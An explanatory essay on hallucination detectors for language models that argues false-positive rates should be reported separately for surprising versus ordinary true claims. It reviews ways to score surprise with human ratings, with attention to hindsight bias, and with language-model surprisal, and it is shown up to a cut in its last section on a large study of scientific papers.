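# Measuring how surprising a true claim is, and reporting hallucination detectors' false positives accordingly

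## False positives and surprising truths

A hallucination detector scores how likely a language model's claim is to be false, and flags the claim when the score passes a threshold. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model states fluently, such as an invented citation or a wrong date of birth. Developers use detectors to decide which answers to hold back and which to send to a person to check.

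Detectors miss some falsehoods and flag some truths. Flagging a truth is a false positive, and it does the most harm when the reader did not already believe the claim. A warning on "Paris is the capital of France" does little harm because readers already know it is true, whereas a warning on a correct but unexpected medical finding may lead a reader to discard it. Some truths are improbable, and several popular methods treat improbability as evidence of falsehood, so there is reason to suspect that detectors are especially prone to flagging surprising truths.

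Counting false positives requires deciding which claims are true, and benchmarks do this differently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself, or gets a checkable detail such as a name or a date wrong. It does not count vagueness or correct details missing from the reference. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, uses a broader rule that includes any claim the reviewed paper does not support. This rule can label a true statement a hallucination, and a detector that flags the statement is then scored as correct. Work on surprising truths needs the narrower rule, since a short reference answer may well omit such truths.

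### From a score to a flag

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets through a common interface. Each detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns one number, with higher numbers meaning a higher risk of hallucination. Most research scores whole answers, though some detectors score single sentences or single facts. Single claims are the better unit for studying surprise, because an answer that makes five claims may contain only one surprising claim.

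The number decides nothing until someone picks a threshold. With a low threshold the detector catches more falsehoods and flags more truths; with a high one it does less of both. Once the threshold is fixed, every claim falls into one of four boxes (true or false, flagged or not), and different ratios of those boxes answer different questions:

- The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that the detector flags as hallucinations.
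- Recall, which some papers call detection power, is the share of false claims that it flags.
- The share of flags that are wrong is the number of flagged truths divided by the number of all flags.

People often confuse a detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of sound texts it flags, with the share of its flags that are wrong, and the two can differ greatly. Lin and colleagues ran a detector over 1,161 authentic peer reviews, 20 of which contained a real hallucination. It flagged all 20, along with 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, so its false-positive rate was 22.1%, but 93% of its 272 flags were wrong. The two figures differ so much because fewer than 2% of the reviews contained a hallucination. If half of them had contained one, the same detector, with the same false-positive rate and perfect recall, would have been wrong in only about 18% of its flags.

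Most papers lead with another figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves). AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. *D²HScore* (2025) writes it as a count over pairs:

AUROC = (false–true pairs in which the false claim has the higher score) / (all false–true pairs)

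A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses the measure because it needs no threshold and depends less than precision-based measures on how common hallucinations are. The second property is useful there because the five models' hallucination rates ranged from 44% to 77% of answers.

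A drawback of AUROC is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) test a detector that measures how much repeated answers to a question overlap in wording. For the model Llama-2-13B, it reached an AUROC of 89.1% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and a similar 86.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When they set the threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of the questions the model reliably got right, it caught 66% of the remaining questions on CoQA and 30% on TriviaQA, and the TriviaQA figure varied by about ten points between runs. Because a user works at one threshold, some papers fix one rate and report the other; *D²HScore*, for instance, gives the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

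### Where the scores come from

Detectors differ mainly in the evidence behind the score. Five families cover most of them:

- Token-probability detectors treat an answer as suspect when the model gave low probability to the words (strictly, the tokens, which are words or pieces of words) that it produced.
- Sampling detectors put the same question to the model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as the warning sign.
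- Self-evaluation detectors ask the model whether its own answer is true, or how confident it is, and use the reply as the score.
- Activation classifiers learn, usually from labelled examples, to tell true answers from false ones by the numbers inside the model as it processes them.
- External checkers hand the claim to a second model or compare it with documents that a search retrieves.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes two well-known designs in the sampling family. One version of SelfCheckGPT computes the fraction of extra samples that contradict the model's main answer. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that two phrasings of one answer count as agreement, and then measures how widely the samples spread across the groups.

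No family of hallucination detectors is best in every setting. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, Li, Fang and colleagues found average AUROCs of 66.5% for methods that use probabilities, 66.1% for those that use only text and 65.9% for those that use internal states. With scores this modest, any practical threshold will miss many false claims or flag many true ones.

Detectors based on token probabilities make the most direct link between "unlikely" and "false", because it is their working assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a low average log-probability as a sign of confabulation and makes no separate allowance for improbable truths. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that such detectors tend to flag too much, notably when hallucinations are sparse or the text is full of named entities. The survey also warns that external checkers may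 flag an accurate statement if the retrieved documents are out of date. A recent discovery that overturned an old belief is an obvious candidate for this error. People can also mistake a surprising truth for a hallucination. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of users, 5% reported relying on intuition and common sense to spot hallucinations, and one explained that the answers "contradicted common sense".

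### What a pooled rate hides

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 true claims, 900 ordinary and 100 surprising. Each group is a stratum, a set of claims with similar levels of surprise that the tester reports separately. Suppose also that the detector flags 3% of the ordinary claims and 40% of the surprising ones (the figures are invented).

| Stratum | True claims | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
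| Ordinary | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Surprising | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% |

The pooled false-positive rate, measured over all true claims, is 6.7%, but it describes neither stratum well. A reader of ordinary material sees fewer than half as many false alarms as this rate suggests, while a reader of surprising material sees about six times as many. The surprising stratum contains a tenth of the true claims but accounts for 40 of the 67 false alarms, about 60%.

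The pooled rate also depends on the mix of claims in the test set, because it is an average of the strata's rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the true claims. If half of the truths were surprising, the same detector would have a pooled rate of 21.5%; if one in a hundred were, the rate would be 3.4%. A developer can therefore lower the pooled rate by adding unsurprising truths to the test set, and when two laboratories use different test sets, the difference between their pooled rates may come from the test sets rather than the detectors. A second detector that flagged 6.7% of truths in both strata would have the same pooled rate as the first on the original set but would flag far fewer of the surprising truths.

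Formal guarantees do not remove the problem if they cover only the overall false-positive rate. The procedure of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combines several scores and, given enough calibration examples, keeps the false-positive rate across all correct cases under a ceiling chosen in advance. The detector in the table would meet a 10% ceiling despite its 40% false-positive rate on surprising truths.

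AUROC can also mislead when it is calculated over pooled tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-examined a leading detector on RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes three tasks. On answers from Llama-2 7B, the detector's overall AUROC was 0.73. Within individual tasks, it was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, worse than chance, for turning structured data into text. Human annotators had marked 86% of the data-to-text answers as hallucinated, far more than in the other tasks, and a rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71. Much of the detector's apparent skill could therefore come from recognising the task. Surprise could have the same effect, because a score that tracked only surprise would appear to detect hallucinations on any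 pooled set in which surprising claims were more often false.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found a similar unevenness among false answers. They split hallucinations into those that a model repeats from sample to sample and those that change each time. A detector based on disagreement between samples separated the changing ones from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the repeated ones with only 0.34 to 0.55. They note that this is partly circular, since agreement also defined the groups. When they used measures of spread that did not reuse that definition, the gap shrank but kept its direction in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Their result concerns missed falsehoods and does not show how detectors treat different sorts of truth, but it does make uniform performance a poor default assumption.

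Some of the gap between strata can result from base rates alone, because a well-designed detector requires more evidence for the kinds of claims that are usually false. A gap therefore doesn't prove that the detector is defective.

### Surprising, obscure, ambiguous

To report false positives by surprise, a tester has to know which true claims are surprising, and surprise is easily confused with several other properties, including novelty. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) defines something as novel if the observer has never encountered it before, and as surprising if it conflicts with what the observer expected. A person can therefore be surprised by something familiar, or encounter something new without being surprised.

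"Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go round the Sun" is a surprising truth. Most people know of Venus and know what turning and orbiting are, and they expect a planet to spin many times in a year, as the Earth does. (Venus needs about 243 Earth days for the turn and 225 for the orbit.)

"Masahito Noto plays football", from the test questions of Darshan and colleagues, is obscure but not surprising, because a reader who has never heard of him has no firm expectation that the claim could contradict. Obscurity still matters for detectors because models invent more about rare subjects, which *PhantomBench* (2026) calls well established. If a tester fills the surprising stratum with little-known names, a high false-positive rate there may only show that the detector is more likely to flag claims about such names.

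"A day on Venus is longer than its year" is ambiguous. It is true if a day means one rotation relative to the stars, but false if it means the time from one sunrise to the next, which on Venus is about 117 Earth days. An annotator who marks it false may understand the astronomy, so the tester should reword such a claim or drop it.

"Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning of his death" is hard to verify. It is unsurprising and may be true, but no record could confirm or refute it. A false-positive rate should exclude it, because the rate covers only claims that someone has established as true. *PhantomBench* notes that verifiable answers are often unavailable at scale for rare and specialised subjects, so verification is a practical obstacle there too. The properties can also combine, since an obscure claim may surprise the few people who know the subject.

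How surprising a claim is depends on what someone already expects. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) gives the example of a person who expects a warm morning, opens the curtains and finds the street under snow. A neighbour who expected snow would not be surprised. Expectations can also differ between models and people, as they did for the footballer. One of the models that Darshan and colleagues tested answered "baseball" three times out of three, so "football" contradicted a stable tendency in that model, while most people would have had no expectation at all.

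Even for a single observer, surprise can be measured in more than one way. Modirshanechi and colleagues review 18 mathematical definitions, some of which measure how improbable an observation was, and others how far it changes the observer's beliefs. These measures differ for static on a television screen. Any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable, but a viewer who knows the set is showing static learns almost nothing from the next pattern.

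A surprise score is any number that says how unexpected a claim is to a stated person, population or model. Four are in use or within easy reach:

- People's ratings record how surprising readers say they find a claim, on a scale that the researcher supplies.
- Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the claim's text, often averaged per token, and the usual choice is a base model, one trained only to predict text and not yet trained as an assistant.
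- Popular disagreement is the share of a surveyed population that believes the opposite of a true claim.
- The annotator rejection rate is the share of annotators who label a verified true claim as false.

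## Asking people how surprised they are

The most direct way to score a claim's surprise is to ask people. The two protocols for this differ in whether the raters already know that the claim is true.

An after-the-fact rating records surprise once the rater has learned the truth:

1. The tester shows a claim, such as "Aladdin was Chinese", and says that it is true.
2. Each rater marks how surprising it is on a scale, for instance from 1 (not at all surprising) to 7 (very surprising).
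3. The tester averages the marks, and the average is the claim's surprise score.

An advance probability records what the rater expects, and the tester computes the surprise from it:

1. The tester shows the claim without saying whether it is true, or shows a question with several possible answers.
2. Each rater states how likely the claim, or each answer, is to be correct.
3. The tester takes the probability *p* that the rater gave to the truth and converts it into a score, such as 1 − *p* or −log₂ *p*. The logarithm gives surprise in bits: 0 if the rater was certain of the truth, 1 if the rater gave it an even chance, and more as *p* falls towards zero.

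The Aladdin example comes from *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), which put questions from almanacs and encyclopedias to volunteers in Oregon. Volunteers who had not seen the answer gave "Chinese", the correct one, an average probability of 0.134 and "Persian" 0.838. A single rater with those probabilities would have a surprise of 2.9 bits. Volunteers gave the claim that Snow White has seven dwarfs 0.986, or 0.02 bits. Asked to choose between two definitions of the biology term "adaptive radiation", they gave the right one about 0.5, or 1 bit.

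The last case shows that advance probabilities help to separate surprising claims from obscure ones. A rater with a firm but mistaken expectation gives the truth much less than an even chance, while a rater with no idea divides the probability evenly among the answers. On a seven-point surprise scale, either rater could give a middling mark.

Advance probabilities take more care to collect and combine. If every claim in a batch is true, raters will notice, so the tester has to mix in false ones. If surprise is measured as −log₂ *p*, a rater who gives a true claim a probability of zero has infinite surprise. The order of averaging also matters. If one rater says 0.5 and another says 0.01, averaging their surprises gives 3.8 bits, but averaging their probabilities first gives 2.0 bits. The simplest fix is to measure surprise as 1 − *p*, which never exceeds 1 and gives the same answer in either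 order.

### Hindsight bias

After-the-fact ratings are easier to collect, but they are subject to hindsight bias. Once people know an answer, they overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Raters judge surprise by comparing the claim with what they remember expecting, so if that memory has shifted towards the claim, they rate the claim as less surprising.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group judged how likely each outcome was. Four other groups read the same account but were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of those groups. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had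 not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and unlikely outcomes gained the most relative to their starting probability.

The students were mostly unaware of the effect. In a second experiment, they tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but still overestimated what they would have predicted. In a third experiment, they overestimated what other people had known. Asking raters how surprised "most people" would be therefore doesn't avoid the effect.

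In the 1976 report Fischhoff found the same bias for plain facts. One experiment used 25 questions that ranged from very easy to deceptive. Volunteers without the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 0.55. Volunteers who could see the answers, and were trying to respond as if they could not, gave 0.65. For Aladdin's nationality the figure rose from 0.134 to 0.321, which would cut the surprise from 2.9 bits to 1.6. A straight line fits the whole set well:

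probability claimed in hindsight = 0.73 × probability without the answer + 0.24

If uninformed people give a true claim a probability of 0.9, it stays at 0.9, but if they give it 0.1, it rises to 0.31. The bias therefore mainly affects surprising claims, which are the ones the tester is trying to find.

Knowing the answers changes the order of the claims much less than the distances between them. Across the 25 questions, the averages with and without the answers correlated at 0.92. If surprise ratings behave like these probabilities, a tester can still use the ratings to sort claims into low, middle and high groups. A fixed cut-off, such as "any claim rated above 5 is surprising", is riskier because it will miss claims that would have been rated above 5 without the bias.

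Warning the raters does not seem to help. Fischhoff asked one group to work as hard as possible and gave another a description of the bias with advice on avoiding it. Their averages were 0.62 and 0.63, compared with 0.62 for a group given neither instruction. Asking people to recall their earlier answers does not solve the problem either. Volunteers answered the questions, saw the correct answers about an hour later, and then tried to remember what they had said. They misremembered nearly half of their probabilities, and 72% of those errors made them seem to have known more than they did. Fischhoff and Beyth call this a "knew it all along" attitude. The tester therefore has to record the probability before revealing the truth.

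Most of this evidence concerns probabilities, and the evidence on surprise ratings is more mixed. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, describe a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people who had seen the results of experiments found them less surprising than people who considered the same results only as possibilities. A 2021 replication found the same effect. In Munnich and colleagues' first experiment, with 112 online workers and four research findings, the workers who did not know the results gave the highest average surprise ratings for every finding, but the groups differed significantly on only one. Their second experiment, a repeat with 166 psychology students, found no reliable differences. Everyone in both experiments had to explain how the result might have come out differently before rating it, and Munnich and colleagues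 suspect that this removed the effect of knowing the result. Slovic and Fischhoff had found that a similar exercise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, although their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. A standard correction therefore cannot fix ratings collected after the fact.

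### What surprise ratings respond to

People's surprise ratings separate clear cases. In *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, Topolinski and Strack (2015) used an existing set of German quiz items whose correct answers 60 people had rated for surprise. They picked 22 high-surprise facts, with an average rating of 5.67, and 22 low-surprise facts, with an average of 1.80. Twelve new raters, using a scale from 0 to 10, gave the two groups averages of 6.97 and 2.10, so the difference held up with a small panel and a different scale. Because Topolinski and Strack deliberately chose the extremes, these results provide little evidence of how well raters would order the claims in between.

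The wording of a claim can also affect how surprising it is. One of their surprising facts attributes the invention of matches to "Johnny Walker". The inventor was an English chemist usually called John Walker, and some of the surprise probably comes from the quiz's version of his name, which brings to mind a brand of whisky.

Ratings also depend heavily on what the rater already knows. In *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 106 online workers each chose a topic and read 15 facts that placed it in a category. For each fact, they said whether it surprised them and whether they had already known it. In the paper's statistical model, knowing a fact cut the odds of being surprised by a factor of about 60. People still agreed widely about some facts. For the topic of human–animal hybrids, 10 of 13 people ranked "furry fandom" as the most surprising. Such agreement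 supports giving a fact a single score, but the groups were small and this was among the clearest examples. An algorithm scored facts by how much the topic differed from the rest of its category, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.27) with the workers' average judgements.

The yes-or-no question used in that study fails to distinguish claims that contradict a worker's expectations from claims that are only new to them. One worker was surprised that a magazine had named Sandra Bullock its "Most Beautiful Woman" and gave her age as the reason, while another worker's reason was that they "did not know this before".

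Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024), in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, tested separately whether information is more surprising when it contradicts a belief and when it is new. They first used invented evidence to give people a belief about an unfamiliar subject. In one experiment, 226 students read that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. In the other, 301 online workers read that an unnamed country should or should not join the European Union. Everyone then saw two more pieces of information, which either supported or contradicted that belief and were either new or repeated from the earlier text. Contradicting the belief raised surprise in both experiments, with moderate effects (correlations of 0.44 and 0.39). Whether the information was new made no detectable difference.

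The result for contradiction is more secure than the one for novelty. Participants did not rate the new information as any more novel than the repeated information, so the experiments barely tested the effect of noticeable novelty. The participants' beliefs were also only a few minutes old, whereas someone who thinks Aladdin was Persian has thought so for years. Still, the experiments support treating surprise as conflict with a belief, and they give a reason not to measure it by unfamiliarity.

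If surprise is conflict with a belief, it should grow with the strength of the belief. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 online workers to guess strangers' weights from photographs and to say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. The workers then learned the true weight and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. Their surprise averaged 61 when they were wrong and 29 when they were right. It rose with confidence when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.45) and fell with confidence when they were right (−0.47).

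So the two protocols measure related things, but one cannot replace the other. A correlation of 0.45 means that confidence accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in surprise. Probabilities given in advance also reflect the rater's overconfidence. On average, the workers gave themselves a 66% chance of being right, but they were right 36% of the time. Guessing weights is also a fairly different task from judging sentences, although making a confident wrong guess closely resembles being sure that a true claim is false.

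Explaining a fact makes it less surprising. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, gave 40 students short stories with odd endings. In one, a woman dries herself after a swim and notices that her skin has turned red or, in the stranger version, turquoise. Half the students suggested an explanation before rating their surprise on a seven-point scale, and the other half answered simple comprehension questions first. Those who explained the ending gave an average rating of 4.40, compared with 5.27 for the others. In a second experiment with 60 students, the gap was smaller (5.09 against 5.56). The events were invented, but the effect probably carries over to factual claims. An annotator who has just checked a claim against its source has also read why it is true, and is likely to rate it as less surprising than a fresh reader would, so annotators should rate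 a claim before they see the evidence.

### Choosing raters, wording and numbers

The choice between lay and expert raters depends on who will read the detector's warnings. Lay raters are right for a general chatbot. For a tool that oncologists use, lay raters would have no firm expectations about most claims, so their scores would mainly reflect how obscure the claims are. The developers of AutoDiscovery, a system that searches data for surprising findings, used expert raters. However, experts may see nothing surprising in a claim that would astonish a patient.

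The raters should be new to the claims, because people who have already seen the answers cannot supply advance probabilities for the same claims later. In a follow-up reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the true outcome of an unfamiliar scenario a probability of 43% on average. The figure was 11 points higher when they recognised the scenario from the main study, and 25 points higher when they said they remembered their earlier responses exactly.

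How many raters a claim needs depends on how much they differ. Fischhoff had two separate groups, of 25 and 39 people, give hindsight probabilities for the same 25 correct answers, and the groups' averages correlated at 0.93. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, converts this into an estimate for other panel sizes. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

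*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlation of 0.93 implies an *r* of about 0.3, so one person's answers are unreliable. The average of five raters would have a reliability of 0.68, of ten raters 0.81, and of twenty raters 0.90. Surprise scores would probably be less reliable, because these figures come from probabilities rather than ratings, and from questions chosen to range from very easy to deceptive, which makes claims easier to tell apart. On this evidence, ten raters per claim is a reasonable minimum, and twenty would be safer, because noisy scores put claims in the wrong stratum.

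The questions should ask about expectation. Goebel and colleagues asked three: how surprising the information was, how unexpected it was, and how much it caught the reader off guard. A separate question should ask whether the rater already knew the claim, and it should come before the tester says that the claim is true. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (Begg, Robertson and colleagues, 1996), people who had just studied a set of facts were told to write down only the answers they would have known without studying, and they wrote down about 20% too many.

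A tester can also ask how surprised raters would be if the claim turned out to be true, which keeps the answer hidden. But people are poor at forecasting their own surprise. In a further study by Moore and Schatz, people who turned out to be wrong had predicted a surprise of 3.61 on a seven-point scale and then reported 4.77. Making a forecast also raised the surprise people later reported, which was 4.04 with a forecast and 3.39 without one. Scores are therefore comparable only if raters answer the same questions in the same order for every claim.

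It also helps to check that raters accept the claim as true, because a high surprise rating may partly reflect disbelief. In seven of eight comparisons, Munnich and colleagues found that people who were more surprised by a research finding thought it less likely to hold up if someone repeated the study. The tester can tell raters that the claim has a reliable source, but wait to show them the source until after they rate it.

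Papers use several statistics to report reliability, and these measure different things. The three-question scale of Goebel and colleagues had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 in one experiment and 0.96 in the other. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the three questions, not whether two people find the same claim surprising. When raters sort claims into categories, researchers usually measure their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Foster and Keane reported a kappa of 0.68 for ten people who sorted story endings by how reasonable they were, and kept only the 9 stories out of 20 whose two endings the sorters consistently told apart. Discarding the unclear cases makes sense in an experiment about explanation, but in a test of a detector it would remove the moderately surprising claims, so a tester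 who does it should report how many were removed.

For numerical ratings, the tester should report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between claims. It has one version for a single rater and another for the panel's average, and the two can differ widely, as 0.3 and 0.9 did in the calculation above. The tester should also report the spread of ratings for each claim, because an average of 4 can mean that everyone was mildly surprised, or that half the panel knew the fact and the other half was astonished.

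## Measuring how likely a language model finds a claim

Ten or twenty raters per claim soon become expensive, while a language model can score a claim in a fraction of a second. As a model processes a text, it calculates a probability for each token, given the tokens before it. Surprisal, a measure that *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) traces to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, converts these probabilities into bits, and a claim's score can be a total or an average:

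surprisal of a token = −log₂ P(token | tokens before it)

total surprisal = sum of the tokens' surprisals

per-token surprisal = total surprisal / number of tokens

Many papers report perplexity instead. With base-2 logarithms, perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the per-token surprisal, so the two measures rank texts in the same order.

Here is the calculation for "Aladdin was Chinese", with invented probabilities:

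| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Aladdin | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| was | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Chinese | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| Whole claim | 1/8,388,608 | 23 bits |

The per-token surprisal is 23/3, or about 7.7 bits, and the perplexity is about 200. More than half of the total comes from the word "Aladdin", which is the subject of the claim, not the surprising part.

### What else raises surprisal

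Length raises the total, because every extra token adds some surprisal. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but predictable tokens then lower the average. Suppose "Aladdin was Chinese" is expanded to "Aladdin, the hero of the folk tale, was Chinese", and the eight added tokens (two of them commas) are easy to predict and together add 12 bits. The total rises from 23 bits to 35 and the per-token figure falls from 7.7 to 3.2, although the claim about Aladdin's nationality is the same.

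Rare names and words also raise surprisal, whether or not anyone would doubt the claim. "Masahito Noto plays football" would score high mainly because few texts mention Masahito Noto.

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured how much of surprisal's apparent success comes from word frequency. They used 15,155 metaphorical words that crowd workers had rated for novelty, and eight sizes of the base model Pythia. A word's rarity in general English correlated with its novelty rating at 0.66. Surprisal from the smallest Pythia model correlated with the ratings at 0.45 after full training, and larger models did worse. The smallest model's correlation peaked at 0.62 after only 128 training steps. At that point its surprisal correlated at 0.95 with how rare the words were in its training data, so it had learned little except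 word frequencies. Novelty in a metaphor differs from surprise at a fact, but the result shows that a good correlation with human ratings may largely reflect word frequency.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. These were the word's frequency, the frequency of the short word sequence it completes, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it. None of these depends directly on whether a sentence is true or on what readers believe.

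Surprisal also depends on how many ways an idea can be expressed. A model divides its probability among all of them, so an answer with many synonyms can have a low probability even when the idea is likely. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of asking what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is correct, but "bathtub" takes most of the probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

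### Two corrections

The first correction compares the true claim with its closest false alternative:

contrast score = log₂ P(false answer | context) − log₂ P(true answer | context)

If the model gives "Persian" a probability of 1/32 after "Aladdin was", the contrast score is 8 − 5 = 3 bits, which means the false answer is eight times as probable as the true one. The name "Aladdin" doesn't affect the score, because both versions contain it. The same formula works on people's probabilities. The averages from Fischhoff's volunteers, who strongly favoured "Persian", give 2.6 bits.

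The false answer has to be the one people or the model would most expect. The true claim would look unsurprising if it were compared with "Aladdin was Norwegian". The two answers should also be similar in length and frequency, because the formula cancels only what the two versions share.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested how well such comparisons match common sense. They gave three base models pairs of sentences, one plausible and one not, and counted how often the plausible sentence had the higher probability. It did in 93% to 97% of pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The rate fell to 71% to 82%, where chance would give 50%, for pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", in which the second sentence is merely unlikely. Surprising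 truths are mostly closer to the second type, since what people wrongly believe, for example about Aladdin's nationality, could have been true. A contrast score for a single claim is therefore fairly noisy.

The second correction subtracts how probable the answer would be without the question:

adjusted surprisal = −log₂ P(answer | question) + log₂ P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose that after the neutral prompt "The man was", the model gives "Chinese" a probability of 1/64 and "Persian" 1/1,024. The adjusted surprisal is then 8 − 6 = 2 bits for "Chinese" and 5 − 10 = −5 bits for "Persian", so mentioning Aladdin makes "Chinese" four times less likely and "Persian" 32 times more likely. The gap between the answers grows from 3 bits to 7 because the adjustment removes the advantage "Chinese" had from being a common word. The adjustment also removes most of the penalty for an uncommon phrase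 such as "U.S. of A.", which has a low probability with or without the question.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a score based on this logic, although they use it to pick answers in multiple-choice tests, not to measure surprise. With the largest GPT-3 model, the score raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33% to 58%. On the easier half of another science test, accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, averaging over tokens reached 77% and their score only 54%. A tester should therefore try both methods on a sample of claims with human ratings before relying on either.

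Even well-controlled surprisal follows people's expectations only roughly. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) paired the same opening with different endings, such as "baking a cake inside" followed by "an oven", "an airfryer", "a freezer" or "a sigh". Average surprisal rose in that order in all five neural language models, and it predicted people's ratings of how likely the events were, even after an adjustment for frequency. However, people rated nearly all endings like "a freezer" and "a sigh" close to zero, while the models' surprisals for them varied widely. A large difference between two high surprisals may therefore correspond to no difference in what people expect, which is a reason to use a few broad strata. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared how models and people rank the words that people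 supply when they complete a text. The two rankings correlated at 0.48, and the models ranked people's more likely answers too low.

### Famous facts and the choice of model

A well-known counterintuitive fact can have low surprisal, because a model learns from what people write rather than what they believe. Kauf and colleagues point out that people tend to write about new or unusual things and leave out what everyone knows. For example, lists of astonishing facts repeat that Venus turns on its axis more slowly than it orbits the Sun. A model trained on enough of those lists will predict the sentence easily, though the fact will still surprise a reader new to it. Conversely, a correct sentence about the colour of the carpet in a particular office may have high surprisal because nobody has written it down, even though the colour surprises nobody.

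Grouping claims by surprisal would therefore put many famous counterintuitive facts in with the ordinary truths. This could make a detector that relies on token probabilities look better than it is. It would pass a test made up of often-repeated counterintuitive facts but might still flag a surprising discovery from last month as a hallucination.

Base models are the usual choice for scoring because developers train an assistant model further, to give the kind of answer that users want, and this moves its probabilities away from what people write. The evidence for preferring base models is real but modest:

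- In the sentence pairs of Kauf and colleagues, assistant training lowered the accuracy of the model Mistral on the nanny-and-boy type from 82% to 73%. The other eight comparisons changed by five points or less, and one of them improved.
- *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that assistant models predicted human reading behaviour worse than base models with the same perplexity.
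- *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found that assistant training mostly weakened the correlation between surprisal and novelty ratings, with Llama models on some of the datasets as the exception.

Asking an assistant model to rate how surprising a claim is differs from measuring the claim's perplexity under that model. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a weak negative correlation between a model's ratings of surprise and the same model's perplexity.

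The choice of model size is less simple. Larger Pythia models did worse at predicting novelty, but in the study by Hu and colleagues, larger models were slightly better at predicting likelihood ratings. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes a more general objection to the theory that people find words with higher surprisal harder to process. He argues that, under mild technical conditions, any pattern of difficulty can be fitted by some language model. The theory therefore predicts nothing until the researcher has an independent reason for choosing the model. Similarly, a tester who tries several scoring models can pick the one whose strata make a detector look good. The tester should therefore choose the model and the cut-offs between strata before looking at any false-positive rates.

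### A test on two million papers

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) is the largest test of surprisal as a measure of human surprise. Zhang and Evans calculated the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million research papers, using five open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and the older GPT-2. Each model scored only papers that appeared after its training data ended. This avoids the problem of famous facts, because the findings could not have been repeated in the training data.

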